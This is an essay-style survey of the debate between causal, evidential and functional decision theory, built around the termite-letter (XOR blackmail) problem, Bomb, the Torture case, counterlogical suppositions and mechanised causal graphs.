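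MacAskill's Bomb case raises the same objection without a blackmailer. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* revises the case so that the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. If she takes the right box, it will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. If she takes the left box, a live bomb that she can see inside it will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because he expected her to take the right box, and he makes such mistakes only once in a trillion trillion cases. He would have left the box empty if he had expected her to take it. If she would accept a risk of death that small to avoid the cleaning, then under FDT she should take the left box, even though she can see that it will kill her.

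Defenders of FDT reply first that it does better on average. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone, whichever decision theory they held, would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter followed FDT. They think it would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents should hide from their children.

Schwarz answers that this depends on whom the average includes. Among everyone whom the blackmailer with a 0.09% error rate might have threatened, followers of CDT lose $1,000 each and followers of FDT lose $900 on average. Among those she did threaten, followers of CDT still lose $1,000 each, but followers of FDT lose $1,000,000. Schwarz prefers to compare how agents do in a given decision problem, however they came to be in it. He grants that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should also consider which problems it will face, but he doesn't think this tells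 an agent what to do once it faces one. He also accepts that neither side can prove its judgment about the $1 case from neutral premises.

Omnizoid argues similarly in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. He agrees that people disposed to take one box do better on average, but he holds that a decision theory should identify rational acts, not desirable kinds of agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares's second reply is that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. Followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves in advance to refuse a Mechanical Blackmailer or to take one transparent box. Behaving as though already bound avoids the foresight and expense that real commitments require. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a follower of EDT takes one box when she can't see the money and two when she can, so she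 would pay for a blindfold that kept her from seeing into box B. An FDT agent would not, because it never expects to be worse off for learning something.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts the advice about binding but not the conclusion. He argues that someone who binds herself turns her later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. She later takes one box without deciding to, so her behavior doesn't show that a rational decision would favor one box. He also doubts that the disposition to take one box is beneficial in general. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone now takes both boxes, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such problems as unfair, but Schwarz thinks this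 restriction should apply equally to Newcomb's original problem.

He also thinks an agent with different desires can resist blackmail without FDT. A proud victim who would rather ruin the blackmailer than give in has reason to refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will avoid her. In Mechanical Blackmail, revenge would have to be worth more than $999,000 to her. This may explain why people who resist threats do well, but it changes the problem, because someone who cares only about money still needs to know how to respond to the blackmailer. A reader of his post objected that his solution gives up the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for reaching them.

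Another defense of FDT is that the agent may not know whether the threat is real. To predict her, the blackmailer has to work out what she would do if she received it, and she might be the person in that imagined situation. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Soares and Fallenstein make the weaker claim that an agent choosing a policy acts "as if" it can't tell whether it is observing the virus or is part of the prediction. This describes what the agent does, but a critic can still ask why someone who is sure she is real should act this way.

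### Commitment as a middle position

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. It describes a "great commitment", which is a decision, made as early as possible, to always do what it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver, as FDT recommends, out of loyalty to her past self. She can still agree with Schwarz that these acts are irrational when she performs them. The post compares this with earlier ideas such as Parfit's "rational irrationality", Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" and Meacham's proposal to do what one would have bound oneself to do. Its author offers the commitment framing as more acceptable, but thinks LessWrong's own view is closer to the truth.

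A third case from Soares and Fallenstein, Retro Blackmail, shows that a commitment made under CDT can come too late. The researcher obtains the AI system's original source code, and the system can then rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. Rewriting itself to refuse to pay would help only if that changed her forecast. But she bases her forecast on the original code, so a system that follows CDT treats the forecast as independent of what it does now. If it expects her to conclude that it won't rewrite itself, it expects the change to make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

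A system that also considers logical dependence reasons that the researcher's model of its original code will reach the same conclusion about rewriting as it does. If the system rewrites itself, she will have foreseen this and will not release the virus. Choosing a policy in advance is therefore enough in Counterfactual Blackmail, but in Retro Blackmail the agent must also recognize that the forecast depends on its decision function. The *Reframing* post replies that people hardly face this problem, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough since before they made the great commitment. That seems right for most people, but less so for software whose original code someone has kept.

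*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the dispute to an old one in game theory about whether to honor a commitment that is no longer beneficial to keep. It redescribes Bomb as a ransomware attack, in which a criminal encrypts a company's data only if he expects the company to pay, since a failed attack costs him money and attracts the police. Very rarely, he misjudges a company that refuses to pay, and it loses its data. The post treats this loss as a consequence of a policy that protects the company in nearly every other case. Critics evaluate the act in the unlucky case, while defenders evaluate the policy, and the post expresses doubt that the word "rational" settles which is correct.

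Both theories have uncomfortable consequences. A CDT agent would pay to stop her later self from using CDT, and an FDT agent sometimes knowingly ruins herself to save $1. Average results don't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether outcomes the agent already knows she has missed should still count.

### Why the objection does not reach the termite letter

Schwarz's objection has little force against refusing the termite letter, because refusing saves the homeowner $1,000 whether or not she has termites. She could open up the walls before answering, and whatever she found, she would still do better to keep her money. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, even a follower of EDT would refuse after looking, since paying could no longer give her any news about termites. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, someone who knew all the facts would do better to pay, because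 the program is running and $1,000 will stop it.

The two refusals also look different in hindsight. Someone who refuses a real blackmailer and loses $1,000,000 would have been $999,000 better off paying once the threat had arrived. A homeowner who refuses to pay after receiving the letter and then finds termites would have had them even if she had paid.

Schwarz also objects that FDT sometimes evaluates an act only by situations in which nobody performs it. If the Mechanical Blackmailer is infallible, FDT favors refusing because a refuser is never threatened, and so never refuses a threat. With the termite letter, a refuser receives the letter whenever she has termites, and she then keeps her $1,000. Someone who thinks it rational to pay a real blackmailer can therefore still refuse to pay when the termite letter arrives, and the letter remains a problem for EDT even if Schwarz is right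 about blackmail.

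## How evidential decision theorists reply

### Choosing a policy before the letter arrives

An evidential decision theorist can agree that the homeowner should keep her money but deny that EDT is to blame if she pays. Suppose the homeowner applies EDT before any letter comes, to the policies "pay if I get a letter" and "refuse if I get a letter". Termites are equally common among payers and refusers, so her policy is not evidence about whether her house has them. With a 1% prior and a perfect predictor, she can use ordinary conditional probabilities to calculate the same average losses as a follower of FDT. She loses $10,990 on average if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so she chooses to refuse.

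Someone who still evaluates policies this way after receiving the letter follows updateless EDT. On this diagnosis, the mistake comes from combining EDT with conditioning on the letter. A logical decision theorist who intervenes on her output and then conditions on the letter also pays, which supports the diagnosis. Soares and Fallenstein likewise treat choosing policies and finding better counterfactuals as separate advances, so an agent could adopt one without the other.

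Committing in advance is a weaker remedy. A follower of ordinary EDT who expected a letter would spend up to $990 on a contract that stopped her from paying. But she can't sign one in time if she first learns of the predictor by opening the letter. A contract also wouldn't change her preference for paying once the letter arrives. Suppose the contract has a release clause, and the predictor also foresees whether she will use it. After the letter arrives, her house is sound conditional on her buying her release and paying, and infested conditional on her keeping to the contract, so she would spend up to $999,000 to get out of it.

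Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct decision theory should recommend its own use. They see some merit in a theory that tells its followers to abandon it as soon as they can, because its own standards reveal its flaws, but they don't consider it a strong candidate for the standard of rationality. They make this argument against CDT, and some of its defenders, including James Joyce, reply that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. An evidentialist could give the same reply, but in XOR blackmail she would be defending an inconsistency that followers of CDT don't have, since they favor refusing to pay both before and after the letter comes.

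Updateless EDT avoids the inconsistency. Its followers have to decide how much of what they know to set aside, which is hard in general but doesn't affect whether to pay in this case. Whether the homeowner reasons from what she knew before the rumor or from what she knew just before the letter, refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability of termites at that point.

However, the calculation assumes that policies and termites are independent. Suppose people who refuse such letters tend to own older houses, so that 1.2% of refusers have termites but only 1% of payers do. The expected loss is then $12,000 conditional on refusing and $10,990 conditional on paying, so a follower of updateless EDT pays, as she would whenever the rate among refusers is above about 1.1%. A follower of FDT refuses, because the age of her house doesn't depend on her decision function. The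 evidentialist can reply that the homeowner knows how old her house is and should condition on that, which removes the correlation. This is the tickle defense again, and it works only if she knows about whatever produces the correlation. Giving up the update therefore corrects EDT's answer in the usual version of the problem, but leaves EDT vulnerable to other merely statistical correlations.

### Whose losses to count

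"Why ain'cha rich?" is the title of a 1981 paper by David Lewis and a question one-boxers like to ask two-boxers. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, and Huw Price turned it into an argument in 2012. They argued that everyone can see in advance that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. Homeowners who pay when they receive the termite letter can try the same argument. The table assumes 10,000 homeowners who would pay and 10,000 who would not, a 1% rate of infestation and a perfect predictor.

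| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| **People who get a letter** | 9,900 | 100 |
| **Loss per recipient** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Total loss, recipients only** | $9.9 million | $100 million |
| **Total loss, everyone** | $109.9 million | $100 million |

Among recipients, payers are far better off. Across everyone, they are worse off by $9.9 million.

The evidentialist can reasonably count only recipients, because the homeowner knows she has received a letter, and people usually do better to compare themselves with others who share all their evidence. But all 100 refusers who get a letter have termites, while none of the payers who get one do. The 100 payers with termites lost just as much as the refusers, but the comparison leaves them out because they received no letter. If every refuser started paying, the average loss among recipients would fall from $1,000,000 to $1,000, but there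 would still be 100 infested houses. A hospital can improve its survival rate in the same way by turning away the sickest patients.

According to Isaacs and Levinstein, followers of CDT answer "Why ain'cha rich?" by comparing only people who face the same boxes. Two-boxers then leave with more than one-boxers, whether box B is full or empty. This comparison conflicts with the overall average in Newcomb's problem, but in XOR blackmail both favor refusers. Payers and refusers with termites each lose $1,000,000, and among people without termites only the payers lose anything. Wolfgang Schwarz proposes judging agents by how they do in a given problem, however they came to be in it. In XOR blackmail, the result depends on how the problem is defined. If it is "holding a letter", payers do better. To get the verdict of CDT, which Schwarz favors, one has to treat the state of the house as part of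 the problem.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* suggests ranking decision theories by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow each one, perhaps through education. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that moving everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the chance of a two-box prediction by Δ. CDT then ranks higher only if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. For the blackmail letter, a policy of refusing comes out $990 per household ahead. An evidentialist could object that this standard is itself causal, since it depends on what would happen if someone changed people's theories, but she gets the same $990 by conditioning on each policy. She could also prefer another standard, and the paper accepts that the right one depends on one's perspective.

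She might complain instead that the letter penalizes her for following EDT. Anyone can invent a problem that penalizes a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards people for always choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, which is no reason to choose that way. They informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. Apart from the chance of having termites, which is the same for everyone, the letter seems fair, because the predictor responds to whether the homeowner would pay and ignores her reasons. The sending rule would also stay accurate if everyone followed EDT, whereas the statistics in the smoking lesion problem would not.

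Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the definition of fairness is incomplete. Suppose a game punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, even though the game responds only to acts. A fairer comparison would be with a CDT agent who plays against a copy of herself, but nobody has a general method for translating a problem from one theory to another. Fairness also leaves open whether to count the homeowners who never got a letter. The stronger reason for counting them is that changing the policy changes who receives a letter but not the condition of the houses.

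### How strange the predictor has to be

People who dislike thought experiments about predictors may see no need to answer XOR blackmail. *When to take one box, when to take two* quotes Ahmed, who wrote in 2014 that Newcomb's problem is "science-fictional" and that no real person will ever face it. He was discussing a predictor who is right 90% of the time.

An evidentialist who takes this line can no longer use Newcomb's problem to support EDT, though it is where followers of EDT most clearly end up richer than followers of CDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* also argues that modest prediction needs no fantastic technology. A predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose, and would need only enough accuracy for EDT and CDT to give different advice. The termite letter requires very little accuracy. If the prior probability of termites is 1%, a follower of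 EDT pays even when the predictor is right only about 51.3% of the time. A pest inspector who knew which houses had termites, and who guessed their owners' responses from a questionnaire, might be that accurate.

The homeowner would have to be somewhat ignorant of herself, though. The paper requires that nothing she knows should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given her act. If she remembers the questionnaire and can tell what the inspector would have concluded from it, her act gives her no further evidence and she keeps her $1,000. The complaint about exotic predictors therefore has some force, because a realistic inspector would catch only some followers of EDT, and a predictor that catches nearly all of them is much harder to build.

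### The Torture case

Isaacs and Levinstein devised a case in which the agent has to predict only himself. John is a prisoner, and his captors flip a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually release him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him.

First, John's captors put him in a cell for two rounds. In each round, a light flashes either red or green. It is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that the light will be red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

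Paying has no effect on the coin. But consider 1,000 such prisoners, half of whom face torture.

| | All pay | None pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Red flashes seen by prisoners facing torture** | 945 | 900 |
| **Red flashes seen by prisoners facing release** | 145 | 100 |
| **Share of red flashes seen by prisoners facing torture** | 86.7% | 90% |
| **Prisoners facing torture** | 500 | 500 |

The rigged devices add 45 red flashes to each of the first two rows, which makes a red flash weaker evidence of torture. John's probability of torture is therefore about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't. Under EDT, he pays for the lower probability even if torture is only as bad for him as losing $100. Under CDT and FDT, he keeps his money, since neither his act nor his decision function affects the coin.

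Paying is good news for John because it suggests that he also paid in an earlier round, in which case the device is rigged and the red light he sees now means nothing. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people of coming migraines and, for an extra fee, also sends them random false alarms. A follower of EDT would not pay the fee, because it would not prevent any migraines. But if she received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had paid the fee in the past. John is paying now for evidence that he made a similar purchase earlier.

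These figures depend on how John should reason when he doesn't know what time it is. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, evidence about where one is in time should not affect one's beliefs about what the world is like. If so, John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once. This happens to 590 of the 1,000 prisoners whether or not they pay, and 495 of those 590 face torture. His probability of torture is about 0.839 either way, so under EDT he doesn't pay.

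Most philosophers who work on such beliefs reject the thesis. It has odd results if each green flash is replaced by the sequence green, green, red and each red flash by green, red, red. John is then certain to see both colors at some point, so the thesis implies that no flash gives him any evidence about the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein also avoid this dispute with Michael Titelbaum's "technicolor" trick. The captors flip a second coin to decide whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John now never has the same experience twice, so the thesis no longer applies, and the probabilities are again 0.867 and 0.9. Isaacs and Levinstein say that this calculation is correct on every major view about such beliefs. Readers who think that memory loss is irrational can replace the two rounds with twins who are sure they will choose alike.

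Torture needs no exotic predictor, and John tampers with the signal himself. It also leaves payers with a weaker argument that they end up better off. With the termite letter, payers do better among the people who face the choice. In Torture, payers and non-payers who see red are equally likely to face torture, and the payers have less money. Their only advantage is in the share of flashes that are bad news.

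Torture is the weaker case in two other respects. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that requiring decisions to be ratifiable would plausibly stop John from paying, though they reject such requirements because these sometimes forbid every option. Under the same requirement, a follower of EDT would still pay on receiving the termite letter. Updateless EDT also handles Torture easily, because before the first round John's probability of torture is 50% under either policy, and the policy of paying costs him $1.09 on average.

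Other evidentialists would keep the update. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining EDT with two common rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world. Critics object that this combination double-counts and leads to diachronic Dutch books, which are series of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together guarantee a loss.

These questions also arise for the termite letter if, as *When to take one box, when to take two* argues, near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. The homeowner reading the letter might then be the simulation. Suppose the predictor simulates every homeowner once, and each homeowner cares only about her real house. Among 10,000 payers, there are 10,000 simulated readings of the letter and 9,900 real ones, and 100 of these 19,900 readings belong to people with termites. Among 10,000 refusers, there are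 10,100 readings, of which 200 belong to people with termites. If the homeowner gives every reading equal weight, her probability of termites is about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. That difference is worth nearly $15,000 to her, so under EDT she still pays. Under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, she refuses, because someone reads a letter in every case, so her reading one is no evidence about termites.

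### Recovering causes from correlations

Some evidentialists make the more ambitious claim that EDT already contains whatever is right about CDT. Ahmed gives the example of a woman who wakes up, finds that her clocks have stopped, and wonders whether to run to work. Running would not be evidence that she is late, even though most people who run to work are already late. Many of them run because they know the time. She doesn't know it, and among people with the same evidence as hers, those who run are no more likely to be late.

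The general argument starts from a causal diagram that includes the agent and all the inputs to her decision. Suppose she treats two facts as independent whenever the diagram implies that they are, and evaluates each act conditional on those inputs. As in Eells's defense, this removes any correlation due to a common cause, provided she knows enough about the inputs. The only correlations left are between the act and its effects, so she chooses as a follower of CDT would.

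This argument does no better than the tickle defense in the case of the termite letter. If the predictor is infallible, paying still correlates with a termite-free house after the homeowner has taken all her inputs into account. An ordinary causal diagram in which the act doesn't affect the house can't reproduce this correlation.

She could extend the diagram with a variable for the output of her decision function and draw arrows from it to both the letter and the act. Her beliefs would then match the diagram, but the letter would be an effect of her decision as well as an input to her act. The argument allows her to hold fixed only inputs that her decision doesn't influence. If she holds the letter fixed too, she conditions on a common effect of her decision and the termites, which makes the two correlated again. An evidentialist with this diagram can therefore see before the letter arrives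 that her policy is independent of the termites, but the diagram no longer helps her once she has read the letter and conditioned on it.

### What counts as managing the news

Ahmed pointed out in 2021 that "ostrich-like" could have several senses. All the standard theories are ostrich-like in some of these senses, and in others not even EDT is. He favors calling a theory ostrich-like if it recommends tampering directly with one's beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill, since the world is no better conditional on taking it. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue over the word, but they maintain that EDT still gives bad advice in Torture because of how it treats news.

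Paying for the termite letter isn't ostrich-like in Ahmed's sense either. A homeowner who pays a perfect predictor and concludes that she has no termites is correct, and she has reasoned soundly from good evidence. The objection to paying has to be that she spent $1,000 on evidence that doesn't make her house any safer.

The further complaint that paying came too late, because the recipient's house was already sound or infested before she chose, would count equally against one-boxing, which many critics of EDT accept. A variant of the letter separates the two complaints. In this variant, a predictor writes to everyone, having already put termites in the houses of people it expected to refuse and left the other houses alone. There are no other termites. Paying still comes too late to change whether a house has termites. Yet 10,000 payers lose $10 million between them and have no termites,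 while 10,000 refusers lose $10 billion.

In both cases, a follower of ordinary EDT pays once she has read the letter, and a follower of CDT refuses. Followers of FDT and of updateless EDT pay only in the variant, where the number of infested houses depends on what people would do.

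## Representing outputs the decision function does not produce

A follower of FDT compares paying with refusing by supposing that her decision function returns each answer in turn. A function has only one value for a given input, so if hers returns "refuse" when the termite letter comes, it does so by mathematical necessity. Any sentence that begins "if it returned 'pay'" is then a counterlogical, a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible. Many philosophers use the broader term "counterpossible", which covers every kind of impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares compare supposing that the function returns "pay" to supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. They say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning. Soares and Levinstein agree that FDT needs a more developed theory of it.

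### Why the usual methods break down

Conditioning on the output fails if the homeowner is certain that her function returns "refuse", because "pay" then has probability 0. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the same thing happens whenever someone describes a deterministic agent and its environment accurately enough. The homeowner could keep a little doubt about her output, but the Cosmic Ray problem shows that conditional probabilities that exist only because of such doubt can mislead. Some functional decision theorists still hope to find a way to condition on false mathematical sentences, which would yield an evidential version of FDT.

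Philosophers usually analyze counterfactuals with possible worlds. On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when, among the possible worlds where A is true, C is true in those most like ours. If A is true in no possible world, the conditional is true whatever C is, because there is no world where A is true and C is false. So if the homeowner's function cannot return "pay", then "if her function returned 'pay', the house would be sound" and "if her function returned 'pay', the house would be infested" are both true, and neither helps her decide whether to pay.

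Formal proof has a similar weakness, the principle of explosion, which is that in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory with this weakness. An algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that some policy leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds one. Suppose someone uses it to advise a trivial program that always outputs "low", where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. The axioms prove that the program never outputs "medium", so they also prove that if it outputs "medium", the payoff is 3. The algorithm may therefore recommend "medium" as a way to get 3, although "medium" is worth only 2.

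The algorithm avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choices. If it could prove that it would not pay, it could also prove that paying leads to the best outcome on the list. It would then pay, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. As long as arithmetic is consistent, there is therefore no proof that it would not pay. With the termite letter, the algorithm can treat the average loss as the outcome. At a 1% prior with a perfect predictor, this is $10,000 for refusing and $10,990 for paying. The algorithm first looks for a policy that provably loses only $10,000, finds refusing, and refuses. It needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, so it defines a good choice but can't be run as a program.

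Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, uses explosion to argue against FDT. Suppose that refusing is the better option and FDT recommends it. "My function returns 'pay'" is then a contradiction, so any payoff follows from it, including one higher than the payoff of refusing, and FDT should recommend paying after all. This argument assumes that every classical consequence of a supposed output counts as depending on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares never state a rule for what depends on an output, so Barnett inferred this one from their explanations and accepts that a defender of FDT could choose a different notion of consequence. The defender still needs some limit on what follows from the supposition, because without one the homeowner cannot evaluate paying.

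### Supposing a false sentence

Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally like an operator called "true". It would take a logical sentence and change the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario in which that sentence holds. FDT would then choose the act *a* that maximizes

E(V | true(FDT(*P*, *x*) = *a*))

The operator would also have to handle questions such as how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Nobody has defined such an operator, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false. That comparison makes FDT's problem look slightly easier than it is, because a mathematician who doubts a conjecture is unsure whether it is true, whereas a homeowner who knows she will refuse has to suppose something she knows to be false.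 Their other example is closer because it supposes that a proven theorem is false. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, they say, one would expect elliptic curves to have different properties. They add that an agent needs only a narrow range of such suppositions, mostly about how a predictor would have responded to a different output.

A comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes a 2023 draft by Martín Soto on why it is hard to build even one such scenario. A predictor who wants to know how someone would react to a coin landing tails can simulate her seeing tails without any inconsistency. If the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the simulated person might calculate the digit and notice the deception. The predictor would have to tamper with that calculation too, and Soto sees no principled way to identify which part of her thinking performs it.

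FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it avoids the "true" operator. The agent receives a graph of logical and causal influences as an input and applies Pearl's do operator to it. This avoids explosion because the agent does not derive the consequences of a false sentence. Suppose a graph has one variable for 6288 + 1048, with arrows to two calculators, and another for 6289 + 1048. Setting the first to 7337 makes both calculators show 7337. The second variable keeps its correct value, which is also 7337. The two sums cannot be equal in consistent arithmetic, but the agent can still complete the calculation because the graph has no arrow between their variables.

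Whoever draws the graph therefore decides which true statements the agent gives up when it supposes a false one. Soares and Fallenstein explain why a computer could not easily draw the graph. The computer would have to find algorithms in a detailed model of molecules or transistors, even when they have been rewritten in another programming language. It would also have to recognize partial dependence. If an opponent matches the agent's move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, the graph needs one arrow to the opponent from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. Other algorithms may correlate with the agent's without referring to it.

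### Supposing a different function

The homeowner might try to avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if she had a different decision function, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this variant, which they call FDT′, runs into the same problem. In FDT′, the agent's real function, *d*, goes through a list of other functions, imagines having each one, and copies the behavior of the best. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modeled *d*. If the agent imagines having another function while the predictor still models *d*, the prediction no longer changes with her choice. To restore the link, she has to return to the original counterlogical and imagine predictors of *d* behaving as though *d* had returned something else.

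With the termite letter, the broken link doesn't change the homeowner's decision. Suppose *d* refuses, and she imagines having a function that pays while the sender still models *d*. The letter comes only if she has termites, which has a prior probability of 1%, so the imagined payer has a 1% chance of losing $1,001,000, or $10,010 on average. Refusing costs $10,000 on average, so she still refuses.

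Alexander Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* offers another way to restore the link, by distinguishing two readings of "my decision algorithm". The phrase can name the particular function the agent actually uses, which could not have had a different output, or it can mean whichever function she uses, as "the mayor" can mean whoever holds the office. On the second reading, "if my algorithm returned 'pay'" describes a possible situation in which she uses a different algorithm, and a predictor who studies her would have studied that algorithm instead. Kocurek, who favors CDT, argues that this reading is enough for FDT's usual verdicts on Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

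He thinks the impossible reading matters only to an agent who is certain which decision function she uses and would remain certain even on the supposition that its output was different. Few people have that certainty, though years of therapy or a series of brain scans might give it to someone. An AI system that can read its own source code is more likely to have it, and Soares and Fallenstein designed their theory for such systems.

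For those agents, Kocurek points to several existing theories of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to the Stalnaker and Lewis account, so that different impossible suppositions can have different consequences. Others, closer to FDT's graphs, extend causal models with variables for facts that could not have been otherwise. Schwarz had worried that supposing an impossibility would break the rules of probability. If someone supposes "A and not A" with certainty, A and not-A each get probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the "not" in the agent's imagined language can differ from the "not" a theorist uses to state the rules. The theorist can then assign "A and not A" probability 1 as the agent understands it and 0 as the theorist understands it.

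Kocurek develops an approach on which supposing an impossibility means reinterpreting the words that express it. He acknowledges that there are vastly many possible reinterpretations and that this is not a complete theory. The approach answers Schwarz's formal worry, but the homeowner still needs to know which reinterpretation to use. Logicians continue to work on these conditionals. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) builds on work by Stalnaker and Lewis and on Daniel Nolan's impossible worlds, but it cites no decision theory.

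### The letter in a mechanised graph

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give the disputed variable a standard place in the graph. Each ordinary variable gets a partner called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the decision rule to the act, and another runs from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. EDT conditions on the act in this graph and CDT sets it, and both also condition on the observation. FDT sets the rule and leaves the observation out:

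E(U | do(RULE = *r*))

MacDermott and colleagues' definitions determine most of the graph for the termite letter problem, though they do not draw it themselves. The homeowner's rule affects her act and the sender's forecast. The forecast and the termites both affect the letter, and the letter affects her act. Her losses depend on the termites and her act.

Drawn this way, the termite letter is a collider, so seeing it opens a path between the agent's act and the termites. In the transparent Newcomb problem, seeing the full box instead closes the path between act and money. An EDT agent's act there is evidence about the money only through the prediction, so once she has seen the prediction's result, her act gives her no further evidence about the money.

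The graph also shows why the sender has to predict how the homeowner would respond to a letter, not just whether the homeowner pays. Suppose she wrote whenever exactly one of these was true: the house has termites, or the homeowner actually pays. Now suppose the house has termites and the homeowner pays whenever a letter arrives. If the sender writes, both conditions hold, so she should not have written. If she does not write, the homeowner does not pay and only the termite condition holds, so she should have written. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such loops by making predictions depend on the agent's rule, never on the agent's act.

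Their framework combines two dimensions to give six theories. A theory can condition, intervene in a physical graph, or intervene in a logical one. It can also be "updateful", evaluating acts in light of what the agent has observed, or updateless, evaluating rules without using the observation. The table shows how all six theories apply to the blackmail letter, assuming a 1% prior probability of termites, a perfect predictor, and a homeowner who initially thought she was equally likely to be a payer or a refuser.

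| Theory | What she does | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance if she refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | Conditions on act and letter | 0% | 100% | Pay |
| **CDT** | Sets act, conditions on letter | 1% | 1% | Refuse |
| **Updateful FDT** | Sets act in logical graph, conditions on letter | 0% | 100% | Pay |
| **Updateless EDT** | Conditions on rule | 1% | 1% | Refuse |
| **Updateless CDT** | Sets rule in physical graph | 1% | 1% | Refuse |
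| **FDT** | Sets rule in logical graph | 1% | 1% | Refuse |

The result for updateful FDT conflicts with a remark by MacDermott and colleagues that this theory and EDT intuitively disagree about XOR blackmail. To build the updateful theory, they reverse a causal arrow so that choosing an act changes the rule. Setting the act to "pay" then also changes the forecast, and conditioning on the letter leaves only cases where the house has no termites. The disagreement they expect appears only if the homeowner fixes her probability of termites before she intervenes, but in Pearl's standard reading of their formula, she intervenes first.

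MacDermott and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of changing a rule. If two agents run identical source code, a physical intervention changes the resulting program on only one machine, while a logical intervention supposes that the code produces a different program everywhere. They say that FDT has an "epistemic problem" because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of a logical intervention. An EDT agent can learn what it needs by observing similar agents, and a CDT agent can learn it from randomized experiments.

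### A policy node without logical facts

Barnett concludes from the trouble with counterlogicals that the graph should contain only physical things. Policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT), the thesis's alternative to FDT, has a node for the agent's policy in an ordinary causal graph. For each act *a*, the agent considers being the kind of agent who takes *a* in this problem, which is a perfectly possible thing to be. She chooses the act with the highest value of

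EU(*a*) = sum over all *o* of P(*o* | do(POLICY = π*ₐ*)) × U(*o*)

where π*ₐ* is the policy of taking *a*. Her policy affects the sender's prediction, and the termites are not downstream of either. The average losses are therefore the same as under FDT, and PCDT also recommends refusing, without using a single logical fact.

PCDT does need FDT's way of treating observations. A PCDT agent ignores whatever she learns between forming her policy and acting, including the blackmail letter. If she conditioned on the letter after setting her policy, she would pay. Barnett admits that this rule is hard to defend in some cases. In one, a benefactor flips a coin and asks for $5 after it lands tails. If it had landed heads, he would have paid $1,000,000, but only to someone who would hand over the $5 after tails. PCDT gives the policy of paying an expected value of $499,997.50, so it recommends paying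 even though the coin has already landed tails. Barnett finds no compelling argument for paying in that case and supports the rule with Parfit's hitchhiker instead.

The policy node represents the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a program this is the original source code, and for a person it is some collection of neurons. The initial state of a deterministic universe would also determine the agent's policy, but it does not qualify because it would not implement that policy.

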